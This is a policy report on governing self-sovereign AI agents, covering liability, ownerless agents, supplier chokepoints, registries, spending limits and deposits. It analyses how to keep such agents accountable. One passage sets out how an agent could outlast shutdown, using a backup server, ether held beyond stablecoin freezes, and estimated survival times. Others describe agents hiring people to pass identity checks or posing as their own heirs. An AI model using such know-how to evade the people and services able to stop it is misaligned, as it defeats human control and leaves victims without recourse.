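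Customers of the DAO, formerly called bZx, had sued separately for negligence after a theft of $55 million. In March 2023 another judge accepted that the DAO's token holders could plausibly be partners.

In November 2024, a judge let a man who had lost money on Lido's token proceed with a claim against Lido DAO as a partnership. The judge also allowed the claim against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the complaint plausibly described them as taking part in running the DAO. He dismissed the claim against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't show enough involvement. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, and had not yet heard the evidence.

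By this reasoning, an investment fund that voted on how D's agent spent its money could owe E the full $20,000. A person who bought a few tokens and never voted faces much less legal risk, and the argument that token holders form a partnership is weakest if the tokens carry no vote.

### Proposed repairs

One proposal is strict liability, which would make operators pay for the harm their agents do even if they weren't careless. Many countries already apply it to the keepers of dangerous animals. An injured person would no longer have to prove what the operator should have foreseen, but would still have to find the operator.

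Suppose D earns $30,000 from an agent that causes $100,000 in losses. If victims have a 20% chance of identifying D and always recover the full amount when they do, D can expect to pay $20,000, so the fraud is still profitable. At a 50% chance, the expected payment is $50,000 and the fraud loses money on average. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win against an operator they have found, but it gives operators another reason to hide. It deters less if D has little money to lose, unless the law also requires insurance or a deposit.

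Qu and colleagues consider making the agent itself liable. The law could give it a limited legal personality, as it does for companies, so that people could sue it, fine it or require it to carry insurance. They consider this because an order to pay compensation only works against something that can hold assets. They warn that D could use the agent to avoid liability, leaving victims to sue an agent with no money. They would therefore let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds, and would also hold liable anyone who materially helped to launch it or benefited from it, especially if it lacked required safeguards.

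A court could order the seizure of an agent's money more easily than it could enforce the order. If the agent's private key is inside an enclave, no official can use it to transfer the money. The foundation that Ayrey set up for Truth Terminal avoids this problem under existing law, provided its human custodians can access the funds.

Hu and Rong also discuss the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which Arbel and colleagues proposed in 2026. This is a company that humans own and AI systems run. It is meant to solve the problem of counting AIs, which "can copy, split, merge, swarm, and vanish at will". Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which ties an AI's action to some human, from thick identification, which picks out one AI as a distinct, lasting unit. With a registered company, E could sue a single entity, however many copies of the software had worked on the fraud.

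Hu and Rong reply that an A-corp closes the accountability gap but not the incapacitation gap, because punishing the company's owners doesn't stop an agent that runs on open weights and rented enclaves. They compare these owners to the "moral crumple zone" described by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

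Their reply is correct about stopping the agent, but an owner who can't switch it off can still repay E. Blaming the owner also seems fair if they chose to give up control, though it would be harsh on someone who later bought the company without knowing this. Lawmakers could refuse to register an A-corp whose owners can't shut down its agents. A bigger weakness is that a dishonest D has no reason to register unless customers or service providers refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

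### When the owner dies

An agent may also lose a known owner. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, consider owners who die or lose their keys, and DAOs whose members stop taking part. The blockchain doesn't record any of this, so an agent that pays its own bills keeps running. If its money runs out it stops, but anyone can revive it by sending more. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral. Their paper is speculative design and gives no real example of an agent that outlived its owner.

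Most current agents probably wouldn't last long. An OpenClaw agent that depends on its operator's bank card stops once the bank closes the account. If an agent has its own savings, D's heir may be entitled to them, but would have to know that the agent exists and get the key. Hu and Fangting imagine a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them.

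E's claim would then depend on when the fraud happened. If it happened before D died, E could generally claim against D's estate. If it happened a year later, E might have to argue that D was careless to launch an agent that could keep running after its owner died, or that the executor knew about the agent and failed to act.

Hu and Fangting respond with a fictional technical standard for Ethereum, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Once witnesses confirm the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

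They then look for ways to defeat their own standard. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or somebody could hide a real death and keep the income. The rule might even give an heir a motive for murder. An agent could also become its own heir under a false human name by hiring people to pass the identity checks. Stricter checks make this harder, but they also make a convincing false identity more valuable.

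Their comparison with animals leads to a simpler rule. The owner of a domestic animal is responsible for the harm it does, nobody is responsible for harm done by a wild one, and some laws make it a crime to abandon a pet. A similar law could punish D for launching an agent without arranging for somebody to take it over. It would apply while D was still alive and within reach of a court.

### Do these agents escape the law?

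Researchers have not documented an agent with no traceable owner and no off switch, which would come close to escaping the law. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun was anonymous but could shut it down. Spore.fun's makers are publicly known and kept an off switch. The ten projects that Yu and colleagues studied all have identifiable teams or DAOs behind them, though anonymous operators may be more common among less prominent projects. But Allen and colleagues observe that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

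A court can hold a known team responsible for its promises to buyers and its decision to launch the agent, even if the team can no longer control it. Qu and colleagues accept that liability may lead law-abiding people to launch fewer agents, but doubt that it will deter people who act out of ideology or malice, particularly if launching an agent is cheap and they can stay anonymous. If D is one of these people, E may recover only what an exchange, a stablecoin issuer or another company can still freeze.

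## Which companies and services can still enforce rules?

Even when nobody can find an agent's operator, some of the companies the agent relies on can stop it from doing business. The firm that rents it a computer can turn the machine off, the issuer of its stablecoins can freeze them, and the social platform where it finds customers can close its account.

To run, an agent needs a model's weights or access to a hosted model, a computer, internet accounts, and money that its suppliers accept. If it is sealed in an enclave, it also needs a valid attestation. Suppliers can refuse an agent only if they notice it, and the agent can replace some suppliers much more easily than others.

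### Weights and hosted models

A site such as Hugging Face can delete a model or restrict who downloads it. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on abusive posts from the forum 4chan. People who had already downloaded the model kept it, and copies stayed online elsewhere. A takedown doesn't affect agents that are already running, because they need to download the weights only once. Takedowns work best against variants that few people have copied.

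Users may also move a banned model to another site. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded thousands of these models to Hugging Face.

A company that hosts a closed model has more control, since the agent needs its servers at every step. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had banned a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations. An agent that loses access can switch to an open-weight model, and may not have to rent a processor to run it. Qu and colleagues note that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosted models, accepts cryptocurrency.

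### Rented computers

Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner, whose terms forbid cryptocurrency work, blocked the servers it hosted for the Solana blockchain network. Those servers held about a fifth of the network's voting weight, but Solana kept running because many other computers had the same records. If an agent's model runs on one rented machine, the hosting company can take the agent offline until it has another host, as Amazon did with Parler.

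On a decentralised compute market, each machine's owner can turn it off but has little reason to investigate a paying customer, especially one whose program is sealed in an enclave. The closest thing to a documented refusal of service is the kill switch that Spore.fun's developers kept on Phala.

Qu and colleagues suggest that suppliers watch for unusual patterns of automated renting. For example, a cloud company could notice an account that keeps starting copies of the same program. But an agent that stays on one machine and pays its bills would look like any other customer.

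### Identity checks for renting computers

A cloud company may know only a customer's email address and payment card. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. They would collect details such as the customer's name, address, payment method and the IP addresses used to log in. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule would also cover the cloud companies' foreign resellers. Companies would have to keep records and tell the government when a foreigner trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

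A person would have to open the account for an agent. This would narrow the accountability gap, but an agent with money could hire someone to do it. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a site where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. The American proposal also covers only foreign customers, so once a company had established that a customer was American, it wouldn't have to verify anything else.

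The rule does not seem to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as a proposal in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In 2026 VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* still described the final version as pending and said companies would have a year to comply once it appeared. VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it has an interest in telling companies to prepare.

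A narrower American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to foreign companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule aims to stop customers from evading export restrictions by using chips in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Data centres will need to know more about their large customers, but the computing used by an agent on one rented processor is unlikely to count as significant.

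The EU has no general rule that cloud companies must identify the people who rent their machines. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal content and leaves it online can lose its protection from liability. This encourages hosts to act on complaints but doesn't reveal who the customer is.

None of these rules covers an operator who runs a small open-weight model on a computer at home, because no cloud company is involved that could check their identity. Reports on large training runs would not cover the agent either, because it uses a model somebody else has already trained. Extending the checks to every computer that could run such a model would mean registering the buyers of ordinary laptops. A home internet connection has a named subscriber, though, so investigators may still find an operator who hasn't disguised the agent's traffic.

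### Money

Agents on blockchains pay mostly in stablecoins, particularly USDC, because they need predictable prices, and this gives the issuers a good deal of power. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, explains that the smart contracts for USDC and for Tether's USDT each include a blacklist that the issuer controls. Once the issuer adds an address, its owner can no longer send those tokens. This works even if the address's private key is inside an enclave, because the issuer doesn't need the key.

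The theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026 was the largest test of companies' power to freeze stolen funds. The thieves took $6.3 billion and moved most of it in about 20 minutes, according to Reuters' *Binance freezes assets after $6.3 bil. heist, crypto industry's biggest* (2026). Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Binance put the total frozen at about $3 billion, a little under half of the loss. A small fraud by an agent would probably not get such a fast response from so many companies.

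One way to avoid a freeze is to hold bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer to freeze them. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026) estimates that $2.4 billion of the stolen money was in these two currencies and may be out of issuers' reach. Models may already tend to choose bitcoin for savings. Wu describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute that gave 36 models open-ended decisions about money. The models chose stablecoins for payments in 53% of cases and bitcoin for long-term savings in 79%. The decisions were hypothetical, and the institute promotes bitcoin.

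Even ether can be frozen on some networks. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. The council froze 8,425 ether after the Binance theft. In April, it had already moved 30,766 ether, worth over $71 million, out of reach of the thieves who had robbed the KelpDAO project. The blockchain analysis company Global Ledger reports that moving this money again requires a vote.

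An agent with ether may still need an exchange to turn it into a currency that its suppliers accept. Large exchanges check their customers' identities and can refuse a deposit, but these checks often fail. The journalists' consortium ICIJ found that after Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to lacking basic safeguards, it continued to profit from hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions linked to crime. An agent can also trade through smart contracts such as Uniswap's, which don't check identity.

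### Internet accounts

Hu and Rong point out that Truth Terminal depended on an X account, which X could suspend at any time. In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of ElizaOS and its co-founder Shaw Walters. Anyone could still download and run the ElizaOS software, because its code was on other sites. Suspension would do more damage to an agent that earns its money on X, because it would lose its followers even if it opened an account elsewhere within minutes.

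### Attestation

A chip maker certifies the key that each of its processors uses to sign attestations. If the key leaks, the chip maker can revoke the certificate, and anyone who checks the processor's attestations will then reject them, although the enclave keeps running. The chip maker doesn't know which programs a processor is running, so it can't target one agent, and a revocation affects everyone who uses that processor.

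Chip makers can also withdraw a whole method of checking attestations. Intel shut down an older online attestation service in April 2025, and programs that relied on it had to switch to a newer method. There is no documented case of a chip maker revoking a certificate to stop an AI agent.

An agent can get round a revocation by moving to another processor or, if nobody requires attestation, by running without it. If the agent's key is sealed, the timing of the move matters, because a well-designed agent gives its key only to another enclave with a valid attestation. If the manufacturer revokes every certificate for the type of processor the agent uses, the agent may have nowhere to move.

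### An agent that earns its living on X

Suppose an agent runs a 27-billion-parameter model on one rented processor at $1 an hour, or $168 a week. Sponsors pay it $250 a week in USDC for posts on X, which leaves a surplus of $82. It has $1,000 in savings and pays for computing a day at a time, and its operator has disappeared. These figures are illustrative.

A cautious builder could have such an agent keep a small program on another company's server to start a replacement if the main machine goes down. The builder could also have the agent hold $300 of its savings in ether.

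| Refusal | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| A model site deletes the weights | No effect until it has to move | No effect, if it has kept a copy |
| The host closes its account | Stops at once | Restarts elsewhere; at $1.30 an hour, its surplus falls to about $32 a week |
| Circle freezes its address | Stops when the prepaid day ends | Loses $700, and has 12 days to get sponsors to pay a new address |
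| X closes its account | Runs out of money in about six weeks | The same, unless it finds an audience elsewhere |

The host can stop the unprepared agent fastest. Closing the X account does the most damage to the prepared agent, because the agent loses its income and can't buy a replacement. If it earned a quarter as much on another platform, it would still lose about $105 a week and run out of money in nine and a half weeks. If X, Circle and the host all acted on the same day, the $300 in ether would pay for less than ten days at the new host's higher price.

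If the agent moved to someone's home computer, electricity might cost only a few dollars a week, so it could keep running on a quarter of its old income. But it would then depend on a person to keep the computer plugged in, and investigators might be able to find that person.

### Mistakes, private judgement and displacement

On 23 March 2026 Circle froze 16 wallets belonging to casinos, currency brokers and payment companies. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) reports that Circle was following a sealed American court order and gave the owners no warning. One address was a smart contract that people used to move ether to another blockchain. Basu's *‘Crypto’s Sherlock’ Says Circle Is Undoing USDC Wallet Freeze* (2026) reports that Circle had restored five of the wallets by 28 March. Because the order is sealed, it is hard to tell whether the court, Circle or the claimant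 made the mistake.

A few weeks later, Circle faced the opposite complaint. After thieves took $280 million from the trading platform Drift on 1 April, an investor sued Circle for failing to freeze the stolen money, according to the law-firm page *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*. *Circle's CEO Justifies USDC Freeze Policy Amid Rising Criticism* (Miller, 2026) reports that Circle's chief executive said the company freezes funds only when the law requires it.

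Waiting for a court protects innocent owners but is usually too slow. Global Ledger found that the KelpDAO thieves first moved the money within two minutes and finished within two hours. An issuer that acts sooner has to decide for itself who is a thief. A reasonable compromise would be to let issuers freeze money for a few days on their own judgement but require a court order to extend the freeze, though even a short freeze can ruin a business that makes thousands of payments a day.

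Other suppliers can refuse a customer without going to court, and some compete with the customers they refuse. The company behind ElizaOS sued X and its sister company xAI in August 2025, alleging that they had demanded high licence fees, copied its ideas and then shut it out of the platform. Whether or not the allegations are true, X has a commercial stake in which agents may use its platform.

Refusals can also push agents towards suppliers that check their customers less. After thieves robbed the exchange Bybit in February 2025, a smaller exchange, eXch, refused Bybit's request to block some of the stolen money. A few months later, German police seized eXch's servers and about €34 million. Less cooperative suppliers may therefore charge more or disappear suddenly, which makes them a poor choice for an agent meant to run for years.

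Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and add that even a few agents could do serious damage. That is a good reason not to rely on suppliers alone. But most agents in use earn little, so a modest rise in costs could close many of them down.

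## Can rules be built into the platforms themselves?

Platforms can build in rules that an agent's operator can't remove, especially rules about money. A smart contract can check every payment automatically, whereas a company has to notice an agent and decide what to do before it can refuse to serve it. But an operator can often avoid built-in rules by going elsewhere. The largest attempt so far to give agents public identities and reputations has also filled up with idle entries and suspicious reviews.

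### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID combines an identifier, which is a string of characters unique to that copy, with a set of attributes. These might include the system's test results, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

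Suppose someone tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it starts several other agents to make the calls, using models from different companies. If the phone service records each calling agent's ID, investigators can follow the links from any of these agents back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that investigators might find them anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

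Outsiders also need to be able to check an agent's ID, because someone could alter it in transit, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary encryption and digital signatures deal with alteration and forgery. To stop a genuine ID from being attached to the wrong agent, the ID has to be tied to each thing the agent sends. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

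A company that hosts agents can assign them IDs. Chan and colleagues leave open how agents that people run themselves, including most of those on open platforms, would get IDs. They suggest an automatic service like Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Such a service would be convenient, but unless it checked identities, an anonymous operator could get an ID as easily as anyone else. Chan and colleagues would let agents without IDs keep using services, but would limit how much they can do.

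Dean Ball, who opposes banning self-sovereign agents, wants a broader scheme that gives unique identifiers to people as well as agents. If an agent ordered a product, the seller could see who owned the agent. People could still speak anonymously, because the system could confirm that a human runs a social media account without revealing who. An agent with no owner would have an ID that marked it as ownerless. It could trade as long as it obeyed the law, but if it committed a crime, lawful businesses would refuse to deal with it and its assets could be frozen. By default, ownerless agents couldn't buy houses or operate bulldozers.

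Ball considers tying the IDs of ownerless agents to their models, so that crimes by some of them could get every ownerless agent on the same model blacklisted. He hopes this would encourage the AI systems that help build new models to make those models behave well. The scheme seems a poor fit for open-weight models, because thousands of unrelated operators may use the same weights, and a criminal could retrain a model slightly and call it a new one. Ball's alternative is to give each agent its own ID. That would spare agents that had done nothing wrong, but a blacklisted agent could register again unless a new ID were expensive or hard to get. Ball says nobody is close to building either version.

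### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

The closest thing to built-in rules in use is *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, people from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025.

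The standard describes three registries, each a smart contract. The Identity Registry creates an NFT for each agent, which points to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry lets anyone except an agent's owner and authorised operators score the agent. The Validation Registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task.

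The identity and reputation registries have been running since January 2026. The developers withdrew the Validation Registry for rework, so the official registries contain claims by agents and their reviewers but no independent checks. The registration file doesn't have to name the operator. Because an identity is an NFT, its owner can sell it along with its reputation.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

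| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

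Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. Many of the others are placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions registered nearly half of all the agents. This isn't necessarily fraud, since some platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users. The analytics site ASPERN gives a more recent total of 941,317 registrations, 22% of which have a readable file. But a readable file doesn't show that the agent works. Only 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts that ASPERN contacted replied.

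Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagging those with a common source. A common source doesn't prove coordination, because an exchange also sends money to many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reviewed one agent after another, reusing the same scores and labels. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent USDC by the method x402 uses, so few can have paid an agent through x402.

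Scores are also very cheap to manipulate. Suppose an agent has nine ratings of 60 and its operator wants an average of 90. The contract accepts ratings far above 100, so a single rating of 360 is enough: (9 × 60 + 360) ÷ 10 = 90. If the contract capped ratings at 100, the operator would need 27 ratings of 100, which would cost about seven cents on Base.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median, which a single extreme rating can't distort, but in this example ten perfect ratings would raise it to 100 for less than three cents. They also propose accepting only reviews linked to a real payment, and making scores more expensive to influence when more money depends on them. The second measure is needed because payments can be faked too. As the circular x402 payments showed, an operator can pay their own agent one cent and lose only the fee.

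Gong argues that an agent's identity should also cover its operator, its software version, the tasks it may perform and how much its wallet may spend. A registry can only list such limits, but a smart contract can enforce them.

### Spending limits

An operator can put an agent's money in a smart contract and give the agent a key that only lets it request payments. The contract might allow at most $200 a day and 20 payments an hour, accept only certain recipients, and stop working after a set date. It could also suspend the agent automatically after three rejected requests. Singh recommends limited, temporary access of this kind rather than giving the agent a private key.

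With a daily limit of $200, someone who took control of the agent would need 50 days to empty a contract holding $10,000. The limit would also have blocked Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 mistake, provided the contract had a reliable price for the tokens. It works whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or malicious. But it would allow a $200 payment to a scammer as well as one for computing, and it doesn't restrict what the agent writes in emails or posts.

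A limit protects other people from the operator only if the operator can't change it. ASPERN examined who controls 481 pools of money managed by agents or similar software. Of these, 100 were each controlled by a single key and had no guardian. Together they held $1.6 billion.

Limits on each agent are also weak if one operator can register many. An operator with 50 agents, each limited to 20 payments an hour, can make 1,000. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a way to limit a group of fake identities by how much honest agents trust it. If honest agents have given the group $500 of credit in total, adding a thousand fake members doesn't raise that total. However, an honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet starts with no credit.

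### Audits tied to the code

An auditor can attach a report to the fingerprint of the exact code it tested. A platform's contract can admit only agents whose secure enclaves produce an attestation with the same fingerprint. Customers then know the agent is running the audited code, unless somebody has stolen the processor's signing key, an attack that TEE.fail demonstrated.

This still doesn't make the code safe, because the auditor may have missed a fault. It also doesn't cover what the agent has learned since the audit. Spore.fun's Adam and Eve, for example, ran identical code but made opposite decisions. Allen and colleagues point out a similar gap for data. An enclave can prove that a program fetched its weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate. Ethereum's specification for ERC-8004 says that the standard can't guarantee an agent's advertised abilities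 are "functional and non-malicious".

Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could read an agent's history just before a deal and certify that nobody has inserted malicious instructions into it. The audit would cover the agent's memory as well as its code, but the auditor would see all of the agent's private conversations.

### Deposits that an agent can lose

Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, proposes that agents lock up tokens before taking on risky work and lose some of them if they misbehave. Repeat offenders would be temporarily banned, and a human panel would review disputed penalties. Chaffer calls the proposal purely theoretical. Its main advantage is that penalties could be collected without finding the operator, because the contract would already hold the tokens.

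A deposit deters theft on average only if

probability of detection × deposit > gain from the theft

With a $1,000 deposit and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500, so any theft above $500 is profitable. Deterring a $10,000 theft would take a deposit of more than $20,000, or more than $100,000 if the chance of detection were 10%. This assumes that thieves keep what they took even if they are caught, which is common on a blockchain. If the contract could also recover the stolen money, a $1,000 deposit with a 50% chance of detection would deter thefts of up to $1,000.

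One deposit may also have to protect many customers. An agent that holds $400 for each of ten customers could take $4,000 and lose only its $1,000 deposit, even if it was certain to be caught. The deposit therefore has to grow with the total amount the agent controls, which is expensive for honest operators. If borrowing costs 10% a year, a $20,000 deposit costs about $38 a week, nearly half of the $82 weekly surplus in the earlier example of an agent funded by sponsored posts.

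Somebody also has to decide whether the agent misbehaved, and software can do this for ordinary calculations. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, the builder of AgentChain describes how the system settles disputes over computing jobs. The worker puts up collateral and submits a result, which anyone can then challenge. In each round, the two sides narrow the disputed part of the calculation to roughly an eighth of its previous size. After 11 rounds, a job of 4 billion steps is reduced to a single step, which a contract can check. The loser forfeits their collateral to the winner.

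No such procedure can establish whether a sales pitch was misleading, so these cases need human judges, who may be biased or take bribes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes referring disputes to a "Judicial DAO" and punishing offenders by taking their deposits and suspending their payments. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose system has its own token. He or she acknowledges that it is unclear when participants would accept a DAO's judgments as legitimate.

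Deposits give operators a reason to secure their agents, but they don't deter a thief who hijacks an agent, since the thief has no deposit to lose. In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) propose adding compulsory insurance and a global register that sorts agents into four levels of risk. Insurance could spread the cost of a large loss, but insurers would probably want to know who they were insuring.

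### The case for governing by protocol

Hu and Rong want built-in rules to do much of what laws can't when nobody can find an agent's operator or the operator can't stop the agent. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an existing activity and rules that define one. Drivers can break a speed limit, but a player who moves a rook diagonally hasn't made a chess move. Similarly, a blockchain prevents invalid payments instead of punishing them.

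Hu and Rong compare rules built into a platform to the barrier in the middle of a motorway, which works whatever the driver intends. A smart contract can block a payment even if the operator is anonymous and the agent doesn't understand the rule. They argue that built-in rules put moral responsibility on the people who design the system, such as chip makers and blockchain developers. These people are fewer and easier to find than anonymous operators.

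But this gives the designers a great deal of power, so Hu and Rong set four conditions.

- **Legitimacy:** the people who write the rules need an accepted right to do so. Building codes get theirs from elected governments, but a protocol may have no such backing.
- **Contestability:** people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through upgrades or expiry dates. This conflicts with contracts that nobody can alter.
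- **Transparency:** publishing the code isn't enough. The designers also have to explain its effects and trade-offs in language that ordinary people can understand.
- **Non-domination:** no group, whether designers, rich token holders or the owners of important machines, should have arbitrary power over everyone else.

They concede that no existing proposal meets all four. Their examples are ERC-8004 and another draft standard, ERC-8183. Under ERC-8183, a contract holds a customer's payment until an evaluator approves the work. The contract can also block funding for a job if the seller's reputation is too low.

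Hu and Rong exaggerate when they claim that ERC-8004 makes unidentified action "substrate-impossible". An unregistered agent can't build a reputation in the registry, but it can still pay and be paid. ASPERN counted 572,437 addresses that had made agent payments and could connect only 1,080 of them, or 0.2%, to an agent it could name. Registration also doesn't reveal who the operator is, so the accountability gap remains. ERC-8183 has more force because it controls the customer's money, but it can only withhold payment for a job, not stop the agent from running. A reputation threshold also offers little protection while a fake review costs less than a cent on some blockchains.

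### Copying the software and leaving out the rules

An operator who dislikes a rule in an open-source harness such as ElizaOS or OpenClaw can easily copy the software and delete the rule. This doesn't work for a spending limit in a contract that already holds the agent's money. Anyone can publish a copy of the contract without the limit, but the money stays in the original. Similarly, a copied marketplace has no customers. Copies can also be stricter than the original. For example, Xiong and colleagues mention a version of the ERC-8004 registry that restricts scores to between 0 and 100.

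A built-in rule therefore binds operators only as long as they need what the rule controls access to. Suppose an agent makes $60 of profit a week on a marketplace, before the $38 weekly cost of its deposit. The operator keeps $22 and has a reason to stay. If another marketplace offers $30 a week with no deposit, the operator does better by leaving.

Hu and Rong call this enforcement migration. They consider it easier to deal with than anonymous operators, because only a fairly small number of builders would need to agree. That is plausible for x402 payments, since a handful of facilitators handle nearly all of them. But facilitators and blockchains compete for customers, so one with laxer rules could gain business. An agent can also send tokens directly, without a facilitator.

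Voluntary rules have sometimes spread without a central authority to enforce them. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became normal after browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites. Agent IDs could spread in the same way if large websites gave unidentified agents worse service.

Few websites have adapted to agents so far. *Measuring the Agentic Web, Part 1* (Davis, 2026) found that only about one in 750 of the million most popular sites publish information telling agents what the site offers. Publishing this information is different from asking agents for identification, but a site that hasn't prepared for agents at all is unlikely to check their IDs.

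### Who would write the rules?

Many blockchain projects would let token holders vote on the rules. Token voting does badly on legitimacy and non-domination, because votes cost money and few people cast them. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that, across several major DAOs, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Fritsch and colleagues studied three large DAOs the same year and also found that a few addresses held most of the voting power, but those addresses rarely overturned what smaller voters wanted.

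Low turnout makes a takeover cheaper. In July 2024, the DAO that runs the lending service Compound voted by 682,191 to 633,636 to move about $24 million in tokens to a fund set up by a group of investors. Holders voted with only about 13% of the 10 million tokens, even though the vote was fiercely contested. The two sides later agreed to cancel the transfer. Attackers can also borrow voting power. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to win a vote at the project Beanstalk, and left the project with losses of about $182 million.

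Chaffer suggests limiting how many tokens any one agent can use for voting and reducing the votes of those who stop contributing. But a rich holder can get round the limit by spreading tokens over many agents. To prevent this, the DAO would need to know which agents belong to the same person. Allen and colleagues find that mainstream AI has yet to adopt decentralised governance to any real extent.

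Standards bodies are more open to criticism. They publish drafts that anyone can read, and Xiong and colleagues discussed their findings with ERC-8004's proposers. The standard has already been redesigned once. But people whose employers have a stake in the outcome do most of the work. *ERC-8004* credits contributors from Google and the blockchain company Consensys, among others.

The same is true of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals at the IETF for finding, naming or identifying agents, some of which deal with different parts of the problem and don't compete. Several come from companies in the domain name business, such as Verisign, which would benefit if agents needed domain names. One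 of these companies, Identity Digital, has recruited the internet pioneer Vint Cerf as an adviser. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's project is meant to show who stands behind an agent. The IETF held a special session on this in July 2026 but has not yet formed a working group.

The Linux Foundation hosts another effort, a "proof of control" standard that would make agents prove they have permission before they act. The group behind it includes many people from the blockchain industry, although the independent security expert Bruce Schneier also advises it (Roberts, 2026, *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*). None of these bodies can force anyone to use its standard.

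Governments can make rules for agents, and an elected legislature has a better claim to legitimacy than a company's engineers. People can also challenge its rules in court. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require financial institutions to ask for an agent's ID before large transactions, but they warn that a government could abuse this to find out who is using a particular AI. National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Ball doubts that the American government could run an identity scheme, because he thinks it lacks the competence and the public's trust. He would prefer a private organisation to build one with the government as a partner.

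It may make the most sense for standards bodies to design the IDs and contracts, and for legislatures to decide when they are compulsory and how an operator can appeal. An appeal can only succeed if somebody is able to lift a wrongful suspension or return a deposit. The contracts would therefore have to give a person or court some power over the agent's money, which the builders of self-sovereign agents are trying to avoid.

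## Should open models or self-sovereign agents be restricted?

Society would lose little from a law against launching agents that nobody can stop. It would lose much more from a general limit on publishing model weights, which would mostly delay the harm as long as other countries keep publishing. Governments could adopt either policy without the other. Limits on release would apply to developers such as Meta and Moonshot, whose models are mostly used in ordinary software. A law on self-sovereign agents would apply to the people who launch them, even if they use weights that have been public for years.

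### Arguments about limiting release

Supporters of restrictions point out that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published and that cheap retraining removes a model's safeguards. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, acknowledges that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if competitors couldn't release theirs for free.

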